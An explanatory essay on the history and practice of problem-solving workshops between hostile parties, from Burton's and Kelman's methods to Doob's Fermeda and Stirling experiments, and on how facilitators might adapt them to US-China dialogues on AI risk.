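# Facilitating Problem-Solving Workshops Between Adversaries, and Their Use in AI Risk Dialogues

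## What a problem-solving workshop is and where the method came from

A problem-solving workshop is a private meeting, usually a few days long, in which influential but unofficial members of two hostile sides analyse their conflict together and look for ways to address it, without negotiating. A third party, also called the facilitator, guides the discussion. This is a person or team that belongs to neither side. John Burton, an Australian former diplomat, devised the method in London in the mid-1960s. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard University, developed it over several decades of meetings between Israelis and Palestinians. His students and associates have tried it on conflicts in Cyprus, Northern Ireland, Sri Lanka, Colombia and South Africa.

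In recent years, scientists, former officials and policy experts from the United States and China have held related unofficial talks about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Their organisers mostly hope for policy recommendations, whereas Burton wanted an analysis of the conflict itself. But they face a similar obstacle, because people from rival states who distrust each other have to discuss something both sides find dangerous. How much the older method can help them depends on what it involves and why its inventors expected it to work.

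A typical workshop in Kelman's style has three to six participants from each side and lasts two and a half days over a long weekend, according to *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011). The facilitators are mostly academics who know the region and the research on conflict, and they brief the participants beforehand in separate sessions. Kelman's Israeli and Palestinian participants were members of parliament, party activists, former diplomats and officers, journalists and scholars. The organisers look for people whom leaders listen to but who can change their minds without changing a government's policy.

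### Negotiation, mediation, conferences and the three tracks

The easiest way to place the workshop is to set it beside the meetings that it resembles.

| Meeting | Who speaks | For whom | Intended product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving workshop | Influential people with no authority to decide | Themselves | A joint analysis and new ideas, which participants take home |
| Negotiation | Officials or authorised delegates | The government or movement that sent them | A binding agreement |
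| Mediation | Authorised delegates, with a mediator's help | The government or movement that sent them | An agreement on a defined problem |
| Academic conference | Researchers | Themselves, as experts | Papers and findings |

Saunders, Diamond and colleagues concede in *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that a good negotiator may also listen, speculate and take a walk with the other side. (Harold Saunders had flown with Henry Kissinger on the Arab-Israeli shuttle missions after the 1973 war.) But a negotiator has to show people at home that the delegation defended its side's interests, and has to produce a text that can be ratified. A workshop participant doesn't have to do either. A workshop also differs from a conference because its participants are parties to the conflict they are analysing, while researchers at a conference study their subject from outside.

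Diplomats sort such meetings into tracks. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, coined the terms "track one" and "track two" in 1981. Track I means talks between governments, and Track II means talks among people outside government. Track 1.5, a later term, covers talks that include officials in a private capacity. Problem-solving workshops normally belong to Track II, but much of Track II is something else. Saunders and colleagues describe a range. At one end, people close to government discuss issues close to its agenda, often in the vocabulary of government experts, and hope to influence policy. At the other, groups try to change the relationship between the sides and focus more on the psychology of the exchange than on technical solutions.

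Practitioners also disagree about whether a third party belongs in the definition. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, adopts a definition that requires an impartial team of social scientists. Saunders thought this too narrow, because the Dartmouth Conference and two long-running US-China dialogues have always had co-chairs from the two sides. The Dartmouth Conference began in 1960 as a series of meetings between American and Soviet citizens.

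### From "controlled communication" to Kelman's workshops

Burton arrived in Britain in 1963 and worked at University College London. In a history of the first workshops, Mitchell traces the method to ideas Burton was reading and hearing about at the time. Writers on social casework insisted that an outsider should neither condemn clients nor impose a cure on them. Colleagues at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations, ran small study groups in which people from a troubled organisation studied their own behaviour in the room to work out what was going wrong between them. Industrial consultants had put workers, managers and executives into joint groups to tackle a company's problems.

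Sceptical academics challenged Burton to show that such ideas could make progress in a conflict where diplomats had failed. Burton chose Konfrontasi, Indonesia's low-level but bitter campaign against the new state of Malaysia and its inclusion of northern Borneo. People from Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met a panel of academics in London for a week. Mitchell dates that week to December 1965, while Kelman (2015), in *The Development of Interactive Problem Solving*, puts the first exercise in 1966. Further meetings followed until May 1966.

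Emery (1966), a member of the panel, gives a first-hand account in *The Rationalization of Conflict* that is franker than most later writing about the method. He recalls that some of the social scientists immediately raised the disputed territories, Sabah and Sarawak, and that the participants responded by justifying their governments' public positions. The discussion progressed only when the group turned to a related question, the British forces stationed in Singapore and Malaya, where the panel saw more overlap between the sides' interests. After that, Emery reports, the parties had little difficulty agreeing on a solution even for the territories.

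Official negotiations had begun by the time the London meetings ended, and Mitchell sees strong evidence that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the settlement. Some caution is warranted because Emery was judging an exercise he had helped to run, and because General Suharto had taken power from President Sukarno in March 1966, which gave Indonesia a separate reason to end the dispute.

Burton called the procedure "controlled communication" because the panel's job was to steer participants away from posturing and repeating their bargaining positions and towards joint analysis. The second exercise, on Cyprus in the autumn of 1966, produced no solution, though tension on the island eased afterwards and official talks began in early 1968. Kelman sat on that panel and took the method back to the United States.

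The attempts that followed in London went less well, mostly for reasons unrelated to technique. The Middle East war of 1967 undermined preparations for a workshop on the Horn of Africa, and the India-Pakistan war of 1971 stopped one on Kashmir at the last moment. After the 1967 war, Burton hoped to bring Israelis and Palestinians together, but one influential Palestinian compared the idea to Britain holding talks with the Nazis in the middle of the Second World War. Burton's colleagues came away asking when, and under what conditions, two sides will agree to meet, even privately.

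Kelman and his associates brought Israelis and Palestinians together from 1971. Most of these workshops lasted a single weekend, and Kelman later credited them with a part in preparing the Oslo agreement of 1993. Rouhana points out that Burton had wanted the group to reach a solution and relay it to the decision makers who had picked the participants. Kelman's aims were looser. He wanted participants to come to see the conflict differently and to carry what they had learned into politics at home. This second step is usually called transfer, the passage of ideas or changed views from a workshop into policy or wider debate. Rouhana complains that most practitioners since Burton have left their goals vague, and that the term "problem-solving workshop" now covers anything from political analysis to the healing of psychological wounds.

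### Why talk might change anything

Burton and Kelman had a theory behind the procedure, and it is worth taking in order, since each step can fail separately.

The method begins by distinguishing positions from needs. A position is what a side says it wants or will accept, and a need is what it must have for an outcome to be tolerable, such as security or recognition. People can divide money or water and bargain over the shares, but they can't do this with their safety or identity. Burton argued that a group will keep pursuing such needs whatever its leaders sign. Kelman put more weight on the fears that go with the needs, above all fears about survival. Both accepted that disputes over land or resources are real, but Kelman claimed that they also reflect these deeper concerns and often magnify them. The hope is that the needs behind two incompatible positions may be compatible. For example,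 a government that insists on holding a border hill may need early warning of an attack, which it could get in other ways.

The two sides do not discover this for themselves because, in a long conflict, each tends to form the same picture of the other in reverse, which psychologists call a mirror image. According to a summary by the research service GSDRC, each side sees itself as peaceful, ready to compromise and arming only for defence, and sees the other as hostile, arming to attack and responsive only to force. This picture can reinforce itself. When one side assumes hostility and acts on the assumption, the other side reacts, and the reaction looks like proof that the assumption was right, even if it was mistaken at first.

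Such images are also hard to correct, and Demirdöğen reviews the psychological research on why. People prefer information that supports what they already believe, and remember it better. They also attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character, but its conciliatory acts to the pressure of circumstances. An image protected in this way can survive almost any single piece of contrary evidence, so a concession one government makes from a distance may do very little to change the other's mind.

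Analytical discussion is supposed to weaken each side's hostile image of the other by supplying the information that the image filters out. When enemies meet in ordinary settings, the norms of the conflict apply, and loyal members are expected to accuse the other side and defend their own. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* (Kelman and Cohen, 1976) proposed holding the meeting under academic auspices, so that the norms of a seminar would compete with those of the conflict. Participants can then explain the pressures and constraints behind their own side's behaviour, which gives listeners an explanation for hostile acts other than hostile character. They may also notice that the other side sees the conflict as they do, but with the roles reversed. The group looks for ideas that would meet both sides' needs only after this discussion.

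The psychology of the hostile image is the best-supported part of this chain, with a large body of general research behind it. The later links have less support. Rouhana criticizes practitioners for rarely saying which workshop activity is meant to produce which change in a participant, or how a changed participant is meant to alter the course of a conflict.

### Settling a conflict and resolving it

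The workshop's purpose depends on the distinction between a settlement and a resolution, which Kelman takes from Burton in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*. A settlement is an agreement that meets each side's interests as far as its power allows. Outside states may broker or impose it, and the two publics may accept it because they are tired of war. It holds as long as someone watches the parties and can deter them from breaking it. The parties reach a resolution themselves, by working together on their needs and fears. This turns their relationship into a practical partnership, which Kelman thinks gives the resolution a better chance of lasting.

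Kelman calls the trust that this requires "working trust" and defines it as "a pragmatic trust in the other's interest in achieving and maintaining peace". Each side needs a reason to think that the other wants peace out of self-interest, but need not like the other or believe that it is honest in general. Working trust makes an agreement less dependent on surveillance, though Kelman does not claim that it makes surveillance unnecessary.

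Kelman also acknowledged that the result can be fragile. The new attitudes develop beside the old ones, or on top of them, without replacing them. People can see the adversary as both a possible partner and a mortal enemy, and a change in circumstances may bring the second view back in full force. Kelman still valued settlements, which he thought were an important achievement between sides that could do each other great harm. That seems right for AI too. An agreement between two suspicious governments, with inspections they can both rely on, would be a very good settlement in Kelman's sense of the word.

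### The ground rules

Practitioners word their rules differently, but a common core recurs, and each rule answers a particular way in which such meetings go wrong.

- Participants analyse the conflict and do not debate it. They try to explain why each side acts as it does, they answer questions directly, and they hold back from assigning blame. Someone who is defending a position has little reason to say what need lies under it, and the other side has little reason to ask.
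- Nobody has to agree to anything. Emery gives the reason: people who expect to reach decisions limit themselves to matters likely to affect the decision, and will not explore what he calls "mere possibilities". In the first London meetings the group decided only what to discuss and when. Each participant judged privately what to tell the government at home.
- Everyone has equal standing in the room, with equal time and no interruptions. Outside the room the stronger side can usually press its own solution on the weaker. Mitchell names the absence of coercion, whether by the adversaries or by the third party, as the principle that mattered above all in Burton's approach, because a search for options cannot start while one side is still trying to force its own.
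- Participants speak for themselves. They bring the experience and the grievances of their communities with them, but they take no instructions. This allows them to follow an idea because it seems important, and to drop it an hour later.
- What people say stays private. Public positions mobilise supporters, Emery observes, and a leader cannot easily move those supporters to a new position. Even to be seen doubting one's own side's line invites the opponent to exploit the moment. The first London group met in secret and had a cover story ready. Later groups have mostly settled for something milder: the meeting is no secret, but nobody quotes anybody outside it.

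The rules make transfer somewhat harder, because a participant who spoke only in a personal capacity, in a meeting that nobody may quote, has little to show a minister afterwards.

### US-China talks on AI in late 2026

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts twelve such dialogues between China and the West. The former US diplomat Kimmel cited that figure shortly before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

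People who attend such talks think well of them. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan credits years of Track II discussion with making possible the 2024 US-China agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sarah Beran, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, says that after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022, US officials used Track II meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then took those ideas back into formal channels. These are participants' own accounts, though Beran's gives a specific example of ideas moving from unofficial to official talks. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, told NPR that Track II talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but cannot make up for missing leadership.

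The official channel has been much less active. Trump and Xi announced a new AI safety dialogue in May 2026, about two years after their governments' last one, and Kimmel had found few details of it by September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two presidents ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans beforehand for an incident line on AI risk. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials with experience of China talks, and six people involved in AI safety or Track II work, to rate twelve possible topics for the official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful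 about nearly every topic. The survey proves little, since it covered only thirteen people from one person's network and referrals. The gap could mean that unofficial participants have learned something the officials have not, or that they are more hopeful because they have never had to get Beijing to agree to a text.

### How a dispute over AI differs

The method developed around conflicts unlike the one between the United States and China over AI. Kelman, in *The Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process and Its Vicissitudes*, calls the Israeli-Palestinian conflict existential because two peoples claim the same land as their national home, and each has treated the other's identity as a threat to its own. Acknowledging the other side as a nation seemed to endanger one's own claim to nationhood. The United States and China can each pursue AI without denying that the other is a nation. Their central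 problem is threat perception, meaning what each side believes the other could or would do to harm it. Much of the work on grief, forgiveness and competing histories that some workshop practitioners favour therefore has little relevance here.

Both sides still have needs and fears. According to NPR, the American side worries about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control over AI systems, and the Chinese side about the stability of its regime and self-reliance in making hardware. Beran says both sides fear being held back, and Shanahan says China sees itself as an underdog. Something like the mirror image also appears, in that some people on each side attribute a cooperative gesture to a hostile motive, which is roughly what the theory predicts. When US companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced AI, the call was poorly received in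 China, and Kimmel warns that Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise. One camp in Washington sees Chinese willingness to talk as stalling.

Other differences change what a meeting has to do. In Kelman's cases the danger came from the other side, whereas part of the danger from AI comes from the technology itself, or from criminals and terrorists who might use it. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told NPR of hearing "a sense of shared vulnerability" in these talks. The two sides therefore start with a common problem, which Burton's participants had to construct. But they may disagree about facts, such as what a given model can do, and understanding each other's fears will not settle a technical question. Private companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge, and their staff are neither officials nor ordinary citizens of a society in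 conflict.

Kelman's workshops ran for twenty-two years before Oslo, and their organisers relied on effects that built up slowly across two societies. Scientists who meet twice a year to discuss AI, however, may find that the systems they analysed at one meeting are out of date by the next.

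## Choosing the third party and deciding what it does

Scientists who meet only twice a year can lose much of a meeting to poor chairing, so organisers need to decide early who will run it. They can choose a panel of outside scholars, a single professional facilitator, a mixed team that includes people each side trusts, or two co-chairs with no third party. They also have to decide how far that person or team should intervene. Practitioners have disagreed about this since the 1960s, and in one case critics accused the organisers of harming participants.

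### Who runs the meeting

*A Critical Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Techniques* (du Pisani, 1988) describes the panel of scholars that Burton used in London. Between nine and sixteen people sat around an oval table for six hours a day, and the panel always slightly outnumbered the participants. Every night the panel met to take stock, while the participants did the same at their embassies. The scholars gave participants a neutral audience that rewarded insight, and they supplied ideas from research on other conflicts. Such a panel brings a lot of knowledge, but it also has a lot of power. Burton held that any solution had to come from the parties, yet, as du Pisani points out, the panel set the rules for finding one. Most members of a panel of AI researchers would also have their own opinions on the questions under discussion, which they would be tempted to promote.

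John Marks, president of the Washington organisation Search for Common Ground, tried a single professional facilitator instead. In September 1991 he brought Arabs, Israelis, Turks and Iranians to Rome for three days to plan a network of joint projects across the Middle East. Marc Sarkady, a corporate consultant, volunteered to run the meeting. In an account included by Saunders and colleagues, Marks recalls that Sarkady's role mystified the participants at first, but that they came to see the facilitator as the person who kept the meeting fair. When discussion broke down or someone looked unhappy, Sarkady spent considerable time putting things right. Participants then asked for facilitation training at later sessions. Marks is describing his own organisation's project, so his account is probably favourable. The arrangement also depends heavily on one person, who may not be able to follow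 a technical argument.

A mixed team spreads that risk. Kelman, who was Jewish, and Rouhana, who is Palestinian, organised a series of meetings for the same group of Israelis and Palestinians over three years from 1990. The most useful member of a team may never chair a meeting. When Montville was preparing a workshop in Des Moines, Iowa, for politicians from Northern Ireland in 1991, he relied on Paul Arthur, a Catholic academic from Londonderry who had gradually won the trust of senior Protestant party leaders. Arthur arranged the introductions, attended the meetings where the organisers explained their invitation, and advised them throughout. The equivalent for AI talks might be a Chinese scientist who has worked in American laboratories and still has good standing in Beijing, although both governments may be suspicious of such people.

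Great powers have often managed without a third party. Established institutions started the two US-China dialogues that Saunders cites alongside the Dartmouth Conference. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Kettering Foundation, an American research foundation, began one in 1986, and the National Committee on US-China Relations began the other. When someone asked who had done the third party's job at Dartmouth, Saunders said that institutions on both sides convened the meetings and others sometimes helped to pay. The two co-moderators set the agenda, enforced the ground rules, drew out the main insights and reported to governments where appropriate. Neither acted as a social scientist. Saunders credits a colleague with the idea that mediation is a set of functions that several people can share.

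Saunders had another reason for keeping the third party out of the definition. Communities from Bosnia to American cities could use this kind of dialogue, and they can't all wait for a trained social scientist to run it. Saunders thought wider use was worth losing some professional expertise.

This is persuasive as an argument about definitions, but co-chairs struggle with part of the job. A co-chair who remarks that the other delegation is avoiding a question seems to be scoring a point, and one who says it about their own delegation may face consequences at home. For US-China talks on AI, the best arrangement is therefore probably a pair of co-chairs, who give the meeting its standing in both capitals, with an outside facilitator for the sessions in which people examine each other's fears. This is a judgement, because the evidence for each arrangement comes mainly from the people who used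 it.

Organisers can also bring in a third group as participants. Weinberg-Kurnik, Nadan and Ben Ari (2015), in *It takes three to dialogue*, studied a year-long collaboration in which German social work students met Jewish and Arab students from Israel. They interviewed 15 of the Israeli participants and concluded that a third partner can help the rival groups break down their "us-versus-them" relationship. Scientists from Singapore or Brazil might do something similar in a US-China meeting, even if only by reminding both sides that other countries share the risk. But the study is small, and students who volunteer for a course in multicultural social work are likely to be unusually open to the experience.

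### Three kinds of intervention

Kelman and Cohen name three ways a third party can contribute to the discussion, which differ mainly in what the facilitator talks about. Theoretical inputs are about conflicts in general, content observations are about what participants have said, and process observations are about how participants are behaving towards one another.

A theoretical input is an idea or finding from research that participants can apply to their own case. Burton showed participants pictures and asked them to describe what they saw. They invariably saw the same figure differently, which showed how perceptions differ without accusing anybody of bias. In a meeting on AI, the facilitator might explain the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look to another like preparations for attack. Each side could then name one of its own AI programmes that the other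 might reasonably misread. In the middle of a quarrel this will sound like a lecture, so the best time is near the start, before anyone has made an accusation, or after a heated session, when people need some distance from it.

A content observation is a comment on what participants have said. The facilitator may summarise, connect two remarks, or point out a subject that everyone has avoided. Suppose American and Chinese scientists have spent an hour on accidents with advanced models. The facilitator might observe that both groups want to hear within a day if the other side loses control of a system, and that neither has said what it would report if it lost control of its own. Content observations work best after a substantial exchange and before a break, so that people have time to think about them.

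Even a sensible summary can go wrong, however. Kelman describes a workshop in the early 1980s at which Palestinian participants said that any solution would have to accept the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as their people's legitimate representative. Looking for the need behind this position, Kelman's team summarised it as a need to choose their own leaders and have others accept the choice as legitimate. The Palestinians objected that the summary was incomplete because it left out the PLO. From this correction, the Israelis learned that the moderate Palestinians in front of them identified with the PLO and belonged to the Palestinian mainstream. A facilitator should offer each summary as a draft and ask the people it describes to correct it.

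A process observation is a comment on an exchange in the room that seems to resemble what happens between the participants' countries. Suppose a Chinese researcher asks an American which dangerous abilities an American company tests for, and the American replies that this is confidential. Later the American asks the same question about a Chinese laboratory and gets the same answer, and both groups go quiet. The facilitator could remark that the meeting has just run into the problem their governments would have with inspections, and ask what assurance each person would have needed to answer. Facilitators should make such comments only once participants know them fairly well, and have to make them soon after the exchange, while people remember it. The comment should describe the exchange without criticising either speaker, especially if one of them is senior.

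Burton and his successors used these tools in different proportions. According to du Pisani, the London panel relied more on theory, while the American teams that ran the workshops at Fermeda and Stirling relied more on comments about the group's behaviour. Anthony de Reuck, who chaired meetings in London, described the aim as moving participants from combatant to analyst, and later to representative looking for a way to cooperate. Scientists should find the analyst's role easy because analysis is already their job, but they may analyse only the technology and leave out their own governments' fears.

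### How personal the discussion should become

Theory and observation can each be about politics or about the participants themselves. Rouhana surveyed published accounts of workshops and found three levels of interaction that facilitators encourage.

At the intrapsychic level, participants deal with their own feelings about the other side, including anxiety, ambivalence and threats to their self-image. They may discuss old psychological wounds, or whether they can forgive. At the interpersonal level, they examine how they are treating one another in the room, the stereotypes they hold and the motives they attribute to each other. Communication training belongs at this level. At the intergroup level, they discuss the two societies, each society's collective needs, and what political solution might satisfy both. Trust and good communication still matter here, but only because they help people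 do the political work.

A facilitator can respond to the same incident at any of these levels. If a Chinese participant accuses an American of using safety as an excuse to hold China back, a facilitator working at the intrapsychic level would ask how it feels to be under suspicion. At the interpersonal level, the facilitator would ask what each speaker had assumed about the other. At the intergroup level, the facilitator would ask what the United States could do to make a safety proposal believable in Beijing.

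Rouhana warns that people who come for political analysis may find a move to another level improper and say that they dislike it. AI experts have particular reasons to feel this way. Their standing rests on what they know, which gives them no advantage when they are asked to talk about their anxieties. Anything personal they disclose could embarrass them at home if it leaks. Most importantly, they may believe that the dispute is about policy. For example, better manners will not resolve a Chinese engineer's complaint about being unable to buy advanced American chips.

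Practitioners within the same tradition disagree about what to emphasize. Rouhana and Kelman emphasize political structures, while d'Estrée and Babbitt value personal experience, self-disclosure and the expression of emotion. For scientists with two days together, the facilitator should normally work at the intergroup level, but can still comment on a personal exchange if it explains something about the two countries, as with the questions about confidential tests.

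### Fermeda and Stirling

Leonard Doob, a social psychologist at Yale, tested a far more personal approach. In August 1969 he and his colleagues took eighteen people, mostly academics, to the Hotel Fermeda in the mountains of northern Italy. Six came from each of Somalia, Ethiopia and Kenya. These countries were in dispute over borders that left many Somalis living in Ethiopia and Kenya, and the organisers hoped for a joint proposal. Du Pisani reconstructs the two weeks that followed.

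For the first week, participants hardly discussed the dispute. They met in two T-groups (training groups), which had no set agenda or appointed chair. Members were supposed to learn how groups work by watching their own, with occasional help from American trainers. They also played simulation games about leadership, competition and cooperation. In the second week they turned to the borders. Each national group had to list its own grievances and then predict the others', but two of the three failed to switch perspective. Both mixed groups then developed their own proposals, but the full assembly could not combine them.

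Charles Ferguson, one of the trainers, concluded that the small groups' success had made this harder, because each was committed to its own plan. Doob blamed rivalry between the groups and divisions within the national teams, as well as a participant who came to disrupt the meeting and was drunk for most of it. Fourteen of the eighteen participants filled in a questionnaire on the last evening. All said they understood the other countries' views better to a large or very large extent, but eight saw few or no innovative ideas for a solution. When Doob interviewed thirteen of the eighteen about a year later, most felt closer to the others than before, but their views on how to settle the borders had barely changed.

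The Fermeda workshop was fairly good at improving relations between individuals but poor at producing anything on the dispute itself. The organisers complained that they had too little time, and most AI dialogues have much less.

The second workshop, in August 1972, caused more trouble. Doob and the political scientist William Foltz took 56 Protestants and Catholics from Belfast to the University of Stirling in Scotland for ten days. The participants were local community leaders, some of them unemployed, from a city in the middle of a violent conflict. The organisers wanted them to build some trust and plan projects together. For the first five days the organisers used a method from the Tavistock Institute, the London centre whose study groups had influenced Burton. The consultants told participants they could do whatever they wanted, then gave no directions. They spoke only to the group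 as a whole, and only to interpret its behaviour. The method was meant to help participants notice how much they looked for an authority to follow. Participants spent the remaining days planning projects for Belfast, such as community centres and a shared playground.

Doob and Foltz (1974), in *The Impact of a Workshop upon Grass-Roots Leaders in Belfast*, followed up 40 of the 56 participants nine months later. They called the results "not clear-cut", but reported that many people felt the workshop had helped them personally, and that some had carried out plans despite intimidation. In contrast, Boehringer, Bayley and colleagues (1974), in *The destructive application of group techniques to a conflict*, found the workshop's goals vague and contradictory, and judged it ineffective on its own terms and harmful to many participants.

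The follow-up interviews support part of each account. In du Pisani's summary, most interviewees reported considerable stress, and most thought it had helped them learn. But the organisers were judging their own work, and they did not interview sixteen of the participants, who may have had worse memories of it. The interviews also revealed a serious failure of consent, since most people had expected an ordinary conference on Northern Ireland. The organisers had sent out a document describing a training conference about behaviour in groups, but it evidently had not prepared people for what happened. Du Pisani also writes that one participant was killed for having attended, but gives no source.

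Doob and colleagues defended themselves by saying that only doing nothing would have escaped criticism, and that thousands of people had taken part in similar exercises. However, none of their consultants had combined the two methods in a conflict this violent. Doob later told du Pisani that the intervention had been "highly inappropriate" at that time. Scientists discussing AI are in much less danger than the people of Belfast were, but they too should know before they accept an invitation whether a facilitator intends to study their behaviour. An organiser who thinks a frank description would put participants off should choose another method.

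### How much the facilitator should know about AI

Burton wanted panel members who had not previously studied the dispute. People who have studied a conflict may have already decided how it should end. Doob's team at Fermeda, by contrast, included Foltz, who had a special interest in African federation, and a lawyer who had worked on the legal problems of an East African economic community.

Burton's advice does not suit AI very well. Suppose participants disagree about whether governments could detect a secret training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. Some may think the data centres would be visible, and others that a state could hide them. Still others may accept that detection is possible but expect the other government to ignore a violation. A facilitator who cannot tell these disagreements apart may spend an afternoon discussing trust when the group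 needed an engineer, or the reverse.

The facilitator does not have to be an AI researcher, and a prominent one may find it hard to stay out of the argument. A reasonable test is whether the facilitator can restate a technical claim in words that both its proponent and its critic accept. Someone with good general knowledge can prepare by reading the papers participants are likely to cite and going through the agenda with an adviser from each side. Those advisers can attend the meeting and explain terms when asked.

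### What impartiality can mean

In Belfast, the American organisers argued that they were neither Catholic nor Protestant, and that nobody questioned their neutrality. Neither an American nor a Chinese facilitator can say the same at a meeting between American and Chinese scientists. Even a Swiss or Singaporean facilitator may have studied in one of the two countries or take money from a foundation there.

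Impartiality then has to come mainly from how the facilitator behaves. Facilitators should ask both sides equally searching questions, and if they let an American finish a long answer, they should do the same for a Chinese participant. Saunders asks moderators not to take sides, but he also wants them to care whether the relationship improves and to let participants see that they care.

A facilitator who belongs to one side may even have an advantage at times. Harth and Shnabel, in *Third-party intervention in intergroup reconciliation*, tested how people respond to conciliatory messages after a case of fraud between universities. In their first study, of 124 people, a message from a third party who shared an identity with the other side made people more willing to reconcile than the same message from a neutral outsider. A message from the opponents themselves also did better than the neutral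 one. An American facilitator who acknowledges a Chinese grievance may therefore have more effect than a Norwegian who says the same thing. However, a quarrel between universities is very different from a rivalry between nuclear powers, and Harth and Shnabel note that earlier research had found neutral third parties particularly useful for practical settlements. A team with one facilitator from each country, or an outsider supported by both co-chairs, can draw on both effects.

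A facilitator's opinions about AI risk are a harder problem than nationality because they are less visible. A facilitator who believes that advanced AI could escape human control may treat every cautious remark as progress. Chinese participants who already suspect that proposals to slow AI down are meant to contain China will then see the facilitator as an advocate. A facilitator who thinks such fears are exaggerated may hurry past them. Most people who know the field have an opinion, so organisers should tell both sides about the facilitator's published views, employer and funding before either agrees to the choice, and let either side refuse. They can also pair two facilitators who disagree. Wanting the talks to be useful is also a bias, but everyone taking part should share it.

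### When one side is weaker

Giving everyone equal time does not make the sides equally powerful. The stronger side can often live with the present situation, so it may be content to talk about misunderstandings and better communication, while the weaker side usually wants the situation itself to change. This makes the choice among Rouhana's levels political, even if the facilitator is thinking only of the group's comfort. Many Israelis and Palestinians who work on peace have rejected arranged encounters between the two peoples, partly because they think it is hard for such meetings to offset the difference in power.

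Which side is weaker in talks on AI depends on the subject. The United States has the advantage in advanced chips, but on other questions, such as access to each other's laboratories, each side may feel that it knows less than the other. Individual participants can also be unequal, as when a young researcher from either country sits beside a former minister.

If Chinese participants raise American restrictions on chip exports and the facilitator replies with a question about stereotypes, the facilitator has in effect taken the American side. It would be better to put the restrictions on the agenda in the Chinese participants' own words and ask the Americans what the restrictions are for and what might replace them. The facilitator can also say openly that one side can impose burdens that the other cannot, which most people in the room will already know. But the facilitator should not argue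 the weaker side's case, because the stronger side would stop trusting the process and the weaker side can generally speak for itself if given the chance, as the Palestinians did when they corrected Kelman's summary.

### Steering too much or too little

Nobody has established how much a facilitator should intervene. Rouhana complains that published accounts often leave unclear how active or directive the third party was, so there is little to compare. How much to intervene also depends on the stage of the meeting. Saunders observes that participants begin by pouring out grievances, and that the two sides often speak mainly to the third party because they cannot look each other in the eye. This is normal in a first session, but it is a bad sign if it is still happening on the last day.

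A facilitator is probably steering too much if:

- participants still direct most of their remarks to the chair after they have got to know each other;
- the summaries contain phrases that no participant has used, and nobody bothers to correct them;
- the group's conclusions look like something the facilitator published last year;
- people ask permission before following up an interesting answer.

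There are also signs of too little steering:

- the same grievances come round again with no new information;
- two or three senior people do nearly all the talking;
- one person disrupts session after session, as at Fermeda, and nobody deals with it;
- participants discuss the difficult question only during breaks, and no one brings it back to the table;
- people are still asking what the meeting is for on the second day.

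A facilitator who notices several of these can ask each side privately, at the end of the day, what it would like more or less of. If only one side finds the chairing heavy-handed, the facilitator should check whether that side has been interrupted more than the other.

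## Ordering plenaries, single-side caucuses and mixed groups

If two or three senior people do most of the talking, the facilitator can chair more firmly, but it may be easier to split the participants into smaller groups. Organisers can use three formats. In a plenary, all the participants meet together. In a caucus, one side meets alone, with or without the third party. In a mixed group, a few people from each side work in a separate room. The best format for a session depends on what the participants have to do in it, so organisers should settle the order of the work first.

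### Kelman's sequence

According to Kelman's *Interaktive Problemlösung*, the separate briefings before a workshop take four to five hours for each side. The joint meeting opens with introductions and the ground rules, then goes through five steps.

1. Each side describes the situation and mood at home, the range of opinion there about the conflict, and where its own members stand within that range. This breaks the ice and gives everyone some shared information.
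2. Each side explains which needs a solution would have to meet and which fears it would have to remove. The listeners may ask questions but may not argue. Each side then summarises what it heard, and the other side corrects the summary.
3. The participants look together for solutions that address the needs and fears of both sides.
4. They discuss the political and psychological obstacles to those solutions.
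5. They work out ways round the obstacles, including what they, their organisations or their governments could do. Many of these steps are forms of reassurance, such as a symbolic gesture or a confidence-building measure.

Kelman is strict about the order. The third party stops people from offering solutions before they have defined the problem, and every solution has to address something that came up in the second step. Suppose an American proposes on the first morning that both countries report their largest training runs to each other. The group will probably spend the next hour discussing how large a run has to be to count. It may never hear that some Chinese participants expect American officials to use the reports to tighten chip controls. If the same proposal comes up on the second day, the group can design it with that fear in mind.

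Participants similarly discuss obstacles after solutions, because people who are already imagining a minister's objections tend to stop coming up with ideas. Kaufman, in *Toward Innovative Solutions*, also gives a political reason for patience. An unofficial agreement has little value in itself, and hardly anyone at home will take an interest in it if it doesn't address the two communities' real concerns.

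Many scientists will find it frustrating to spend a whole day without proposing anything, because they solve problems for a living. The facilitator can write early proposals, without names, on a list that everyone can see, and promise to return to them. There is little hard evidence that leaving solutions until late works better than another order. Rouhana asks practitioners to describe their workshops in enough detail for others to repeat them. Until they do, the case for this order rests on long experience and a plausible argument.

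### ARIA, which starts with an argument

Jay Rothman, a conflict resolution scholar, devised a four-phase sequence called ARIA (adversarial, reflexive, integrative and action). Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, call the same phases antagonism, resonance, invention and action. The last three are close to Kelman's steps. In the reflexive phase, people explain why they hold their positions. In the integrative phase they look for ideas together, and in the action phase they plan what to do. In the adversarial phase, however, participants argue their side's case against the other's, which Kelman asks them to avoid.

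Kaufman, who ran many such workshops at the University of Maryland, instructs facilitators to give each side twenty minutes to prepare for a debate. The side that wants to change the status quo speaks first. The debate then runs for at least half an hour, and the facilitators rule out any talk of solutions. Afterwards the sides argue each other's case, usually in its most extreme form.

Kaufman admits that this phase often becomes a "dialogue of the deaf", but still thinks it necessary. It establishes what the two sides disagree about and lets people express anger that might otherwise get in the way later. Each delegation also learns that the people opposite are committed spokespeople who might persuade others at home and will not simply give in.

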